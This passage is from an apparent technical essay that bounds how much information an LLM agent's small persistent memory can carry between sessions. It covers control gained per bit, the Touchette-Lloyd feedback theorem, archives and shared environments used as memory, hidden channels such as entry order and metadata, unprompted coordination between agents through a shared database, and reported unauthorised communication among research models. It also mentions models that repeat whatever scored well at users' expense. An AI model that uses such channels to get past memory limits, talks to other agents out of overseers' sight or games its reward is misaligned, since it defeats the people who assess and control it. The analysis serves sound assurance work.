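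Longer details fill the store even faster. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) considers an agent that has seen N random strings of r bits each and must later repeat one of them, without knowing in advance which. If the agent has B bits of memory and can't look the string up again, it succeeds with probability at most about B/(Nr) + 1/r. For 1,000 random 128-bit passwords and 12,800 bits of memory, that limit is about 11%.

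The bits that store a general lesson can help with every problem, while a memorised answer helps with only one. If an agent picks the note that scores best on a large and varied set of problems, a tight limit will therefore tend to exclude memorised detail before general lessons. Akinwande and colleagues saw this when they gave some of their training images random labels. Accuracy fell on both the training images and new ones, because short descriptions could not store the wrong labels, whereas ordinary neural networks can memorise such labels completely.

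However, this tendency depends on how the agent chooses what to keep. Space in a badly written note can be wasted on a single example, as partly happened when the optimised HotpotQA instructions included the population of Madeira. In some kinds of work, the details are most of what there is to learn. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) examines data that fall into many separate types. With 1,000 equally common types and 1,000 examples, about 370 types appear exactly once, and an accurate learner has to remember much of each of those single examples. After about 6,900 examples, only around seven types appear exactly once, and an earlier proof that memorisation is necessary no longer gives a useful limit. A support agent whose customers each have an unusual set-up would therefore lose much more from a tight cap than one whose customers mostly have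 the same few problems.

The general lessons that remain may be bad ones. "Repeat whatever scored well" is as short as "check the result before answering" and applies as widely. Shao and colleagues found that leading models readily repeated whatever scored well, at their users' expense.

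## When the world outside the model helps to decode the note

The damage that a stored lesson or a single stored fact can do has little to do with its length. An agent that remembers a server's administrator password can log in and change everything on that server. To do so, it relies on both the frozen model's skill and the access that the server grants. The decoder D therefore includes parts of the outside world, and the effect of a few stored bits depends on how that world responds to them.

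### How much control one bit can add

Bits of optimisation measure how far an agent can steer an outcome. Suppose an agent receives a randomly chosen goal and then acts. Its optimisation is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is the average number of bits an observer who sees only the outcome learns about the goal.

A lamp has two switches and is on whenever exactly one of them is up. A coin toss sets the first switch and an agent sets the second. An agent that can't see the first switch has no control over the lamp, which is on half the time whatever the agent does. Seeing that switch lets the agent always produce the result it wants, so one observed bit has added one bit of optimisation.

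Observing n bits can add more than n bits of optimisation. Suppose a channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs only zeros. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so it controls about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. If the agent observes the password first, it controls a million bits, and those 50 observed bits have multiplied its control by 2^50, or about 10^15.

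One bit of information about the channel can add far more than one bit of control. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the channel accepts only even numbers or only odd ones. An agent that sends million-bit numbers without knowing the result gets half of them through. If it knows the result, it can get every number through by setting the last binary digit to match, and it gains almost 500,000 bits of control.

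Neither the password nor the coin toss contains the message. An outcome can't reflect more bits of the goal than the agent puts into its action, so reflecting a million bits of the goal takes an action of at least a million bits. In an agent with a small store, the goal can come from the user and the message from the frozen model, in which case the note only has to open the channel.

### Why the world has to be ready

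Someone can move money with a bank password only because the bank already holds the account and follows certain rules. They also have to know what a bank is and where to type the password. On this view, a few bits have large effects only where the world is already set up to respond to them, and we should count the agent's knowledge of that set-up as well as the password.

In a toy world of a billion bits, the laws are a list of instructions such as "if these two bits match, swap those two". Each instruction names four positions, and each position takes 30 bits to specify. A lock that guards a million bits needs a million instructions, which take 120 million bits to write out, far more than the million bits of control the lock provides. But the instructions are almost identical, so a loop can describe them all in about 140 bits. A short description of regular laws can therefore give an agent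 a lot of control.

The laws of nature are regular in this sense, so a few bits can have large effects without a purpose-built lock. Naming the catalyst that helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia takes very few bits, and knowing it lets people produce fertiliser on an enormous scale.

The password alone achieves nothing, as the objection says. But this is little reassurance about a k-bit store, because the frozen model already contains information about banks and chemistry, so the note needs to hold only the password.

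### A theorem that seems to disagree

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that feedback is worth at most one bit per bit observed. Their theorem concerns a controller that tries to make the state of a system more predictable. Let X be the state before the controller acts, C its action and X′ the state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). A blind controller chooses C without any information about X, while a controller with feedback can look at X first. The theorem is

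ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve. The lamp reaches this limit exactly, and Touchette and Lloyd use an equivalent example, in which the controller either flips a random bit or leaves it alone.

The proof rests on an observation that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe in more detail. A controller with feedback behaves like a collection of blind controllers, each of which acts on a narrower range of states:

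1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does the same thing whatever the state, as a blind controller would, so H(X|c) − H(X′|c) is at most ΔH_blind.
2. Averaging over all actions gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_blind.
3. H(X) equals H(X|C) + I(X;C), and H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Substituting these gives the theorem.

*Proof Explained* points out that the baseline is easy to misread. ΔH_blind is the best result a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution, not just the one the controller actually faces. One of the article's examples has a five-bit state and a five-bit action. If the two match, the state becomes 00000; otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random.

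Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A controller that sees which one it is removes the one bit of uncertainty. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, an increase of about 2.5 bits. From this starting point, observing one bit therefore improves the entropy reduction by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because a blind controller can achieve a change of zero if the state is certain from the start, and the sighted controller's reduction of one bit does not exceed that zero plus the one bit observed.

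The password example is compatible with the theorem for the same reason. Suppose the right password erases a million random bits. A controller that knows the password reduces the entropy by a million bits, while one that has to guess reduces it by almost nothing. But the baseline also includes the case where the password is always the same, and a blind controller can then erase the million bits too. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits. In the version with the channel, entropy reduction doesn't measure the agent's control at all, because the channel's output is certain to be all zeros if nobody acts and so has no uncertainty to remove.

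The theorem is more restrictive where there is no such shortcut. *Do-Divergence* discusses a related bound for a device that sorts gas molecules, and concludes that to sort n molecules, the device's actions must carry at least n bits of information about them. Stored information can also go out of date. Small differences keep growing in a chaotic system, and Touchette and Lloyd show that a controller needs a steady supply of new observations. If uncertainty about the state doubles at every step, a 20-bit note about the starting position is useless after about 20 steps. A cap on stored state does little in such a system if the agent can observe it again during the session.

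### A limit on average payoffs

One general limit still holds in the password example. Compared with a random k-bit note, the right note can multiply an agent's average payoff by at most 2^k, because the random note matches the right one with probability 2^−k. This assumes the payoff is never negative (for example, 1 for success and 0 for failure).

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) presents the general version, called the "miracle" theorem, which covers every payoff between 0 and 1. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a similar quantity, the largest factor by which an observation can improve the chance of guessing anything about a secret.

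Both earlier examples reach this limit. Seeing the switch doubles the chance of the desired result, from one half to certainty, and the 50-bit password multiplies the chance of opening the channel by 2^50.

| Measure of effect | Most that k observed bits can add |
|---|---|
| Optimisation: what the outcome reveals about a random goal | No limit that depends on k alone |
| Entropy reduction: how much more predictable the system becomes | k bits above the best blind result from any starting distribution |
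| Average payoff, if never negative | A factor of 2^k above the best blind result |

The limit on payoffs can be useful when the store is very small. If an agent with a random 10-bit note breaks into a system once in a billion attempts, no rule for writing the note can raise the rate above about one in a million.

The limit also assumes that mistakes carry no penalty. If a wrong password sets off an alarm, an agent without the note may do best not to try, which gets it zero reward. With the note its reward is positive, so no finite factor bounds the improvement.

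Mestel also uses an example by Smith to show why average information can be a poor measure of risk. A system reveals a whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. For a 256-bit key, the mutual information is only 32 bits, which doesn't show that a thief could get the whole key. An assessor who estimated the average information in an agent's notes could underestimate the risk in the same way, so the size of the store is the safer figure to use.

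### Four conditions for a guarantee

The counting bound and the limit on payoffs both treat the note as the only link between earlier and later sessions. For an agent that does real work, this requires four conditions:

1. Nothing else that an earlier session wrote or changed reaches a later one.
2. Earlier sessions do not influence the inputs that later sessions receive.
3. The k bits include everything the software carries over.
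4. The same decoder reads every note.

Few useful agents meet all four. A coding agent, for example, exists to leave lasting changes in files.

### A fingerprint for a document of any size

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Many possible files share each fingerprint, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same one. If an outside archive looks up files by fingerprint, a 256-bit note can retrieve a document of any size from it. A 1,000-bit store has room for three fingerprints, and the two Hermes memory files have room for 111. A web address works similarly, but the site's owner can change what it leads to.

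How much this matters depends on who can write to the archive. If the developer filled it before the first session and nobody has changed it since, the archive is part of D, like the decoder with *Hamlet* built in. The note only selects a document, which takes 20 bits if there are a million to choose from, and none of the documents contains anything the agent has learned.

If an earlier session could add a file to the archive, the archive is part of the store. An agent that had saved its table of 10,000 account labels there could recall every label, whereas a 1,000-bit store alone allows an average accuracy of at most about 68%. The bound still holds, but the agent had more than 1,000 bits of storage because it could also write to the archive.

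Without the archive, the agent can still use the fingerprint to check whether a file is the right one, but not to reconstruct a long document. An assessor therefore has to ask what the agent can look up as well as what it stores.

### The environment as memory

Several papers treat the outside world as part of an agent's memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a deterministic language model with a limited input length is only a finite-state machine. Adding an outside memory that the model can read and write removes this restriction. Schuurmans proved that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, could then exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

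*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that existing models, and even models with random weights, can perform universal computation just by generating text one token at a time. So text that one session leaves for another can do much more than record a few facts.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically how surroundings can replace internal memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page so she doesn't have to remember the page number. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove at least one observation from it without losing information about what the agent will see next.

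They then trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, rewarding them only for reaching it. Agents with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path did better than agents with 64 that could not. In another experiment, each agent left a trail that gradually faded. Agents with 256 weights that could see their own trails did at least as well as larger agents without trails, although their training did not explicitly reward leaving or following a trail.

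These agents are tiny, and Martin and colleagues measured memory by the number of weights instead of by the size of a store that survives a reset. But the experiments show that an agent can come to rely on outside memory without anybody intending it. A developer therefore can't rule out such memory by checking that the agent has no instruction or incentive to create it.

Stigmergy is biologists' term for coordination through traces in the environment, and ant trails are the standard example. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (Krishnan, 2026) models agents that lay and follow chemical trails to shorten their journeys. The trails act as a shared memory.

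*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models. Each of four agents had a short arithmetic task and a small database that its instructions presented as its own workspace. The instructions did not mention other agents, but two of the agents each needed a number that only the other could calculate. In one run, one agent could work out 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326.

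All four shared the database. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs of one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 runs of a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private database, they never did. The agents were using one another's notes, so each agent's effective store was as large as everything the others had written. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that developers separate the data of different agents and log whatever they share.

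This also happens outside experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication among its research models often began when an agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as external memory.

An assessor can allow for this by adding a second number to the guarantee. Let b be the number of bits outside the store that earlier sessions could have changed and later sessions can read. The store and these outside data together have at most 2^(k+b) possible states, so k + b replaces k in the bounds. If a coding agent with a 1,000-bit store can write and reread a 50-kilobyte program, b is 400,000 and the total is 401,000 bits. The store then holds only about 0.25% of what the agent can carry over.

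Small channels also add up. If a support agent closes 100 tickets a day and sets one yes/no field on each, then after a year later sessions can read 36,500 bits from those fields, more than the raw size of the Hermes files.

Some channels grow much more slowly. Mestel considers two parties that use the same deterministic system, such as a scheduler that decides whose job runs next. If the system has a finite number of states, the information one party can pass to the other grows either in proportion to the number of steps or only with its logarithm. Over a million steps, that can mean roughly a million bits or roughly 20. An efficient algorithm can determine which case applies, so an assessor could use it to check simple shared components. Mestel leaves systems that behave randomly as an open problem, and a website or an office full of people is far too complicated to analyse this way.

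### Inputs that earlier sessions helped to shape

People can also carry information from one session to the next. A user may paste in last week's answer and ask the agent to continue, or act on its advice and come back to describe the result. Nobody can say how many bits a person remembers, so a value of b that included people would be a guess.

An agent can also influence its later inputs without leaving any message. If it gives refunds too freely, more customers will ask for refunds, and fewer of the other customers may write. The mix of requests then depends on what the agent did earlier, even if its store is empty and every request is new.

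The version of the counting bound that concerns the past still holds in these cases, because it never covered what the inputs contain. An assessor should therefore state the guarantee as a limit on what the store adds to a given series of inputs. The assessor can test this by running the agent twice on the same recorded inputs, once with its real note and once with an empty store. Any systematic difference in its behaviour must come from the note.

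The comparison can't show how the agent would have changed the inputs that followed. To learn that, an assessor has to watch the agent's effects on its users and surroundings over many sessions, and knowing the size of the store helps little.

### Bits that nobody counted

A limit on visible text can miss other data that the software saves. A file has a name and a date as well as contents, and a list of entries has an order. Software may also keep settings, cached results or the state of its random number generator. Any of these can depend on what happened earlier, even if nobody meant them to store information.

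To measure the store properly, an assessor counts how many versions of the complete saved state a later session could distinguish. If there are M, the effective size of the store is log₂ M bits. For example, if an agent can choose the order of ten distinct entries, the 3,628,800 possible orders add almost 22 bits. This is minor for the Hermes files, but it would more than double a 20-bit store.

Developers can meet this condition more easily than the others because they control the saved data. The software can copy exactly k bits into a fresh, standard environment at the start of each session and delete everything else. The guarantee then covers all saved data, and the assessor doesn't have to recognise every possible hiding place.

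### Replacing the model

Suppose a developer replaces an agent's frozen model with a new one but keeps the notes the old model stored. If the choice of model doesn't depend on anything that happened in earlier sessions, the counting bound still applies, because software that runs one model until June and another afterwards is itself a fixed decoder. The store can still select at most 2^k behaviours, but they are no longer the ones the developer tested.

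The new model may do far more with an old note. Given "Find out why the server refuses connections", a weak model might read an error log, while a strong one might break through the server's defences. Other notes, such as a 13-number update designed for a particular set of weights, may lose their meaning.

Small differences between decoders can matter a great deal. Of the nine models that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested, some saved an intermediate result in every run and others never did, and how advanced a developer considered its model didn't predict which. The surrounding software also matters. With the same model and database, removing an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting reduced the number of runs in which any of OpenAI's gpt-6-astra agents read another agent's entry from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50.

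The limit on remembered information fails if the developer trains the new model on records of the agent's earlier sessions, or if an engineer adds facts from old logs to the permanent instructions. Emptying the store doesn't remove that information, because it is now in D.

An assessor would therefore limit the guarantee to one version of the model and its software, including the tools and archives the model can use. When any of these changes, the developer can empty the store or repeat the tests with the stored notes. The developer also needs to know whether data from earlier sessions went into the new version.

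With these changes, the guarantee for a 1,000-bit store would be roughly that, as long as this version of the decoder stays in use, later outputs reveal on average at most 1,000 + b bits about earlier sessions beyond what the inputs already contain. The assessor has to give a figure for b and list the outside systems it covers. If nobody can bound b, the guarantee applies to the store but not to the whole agent.
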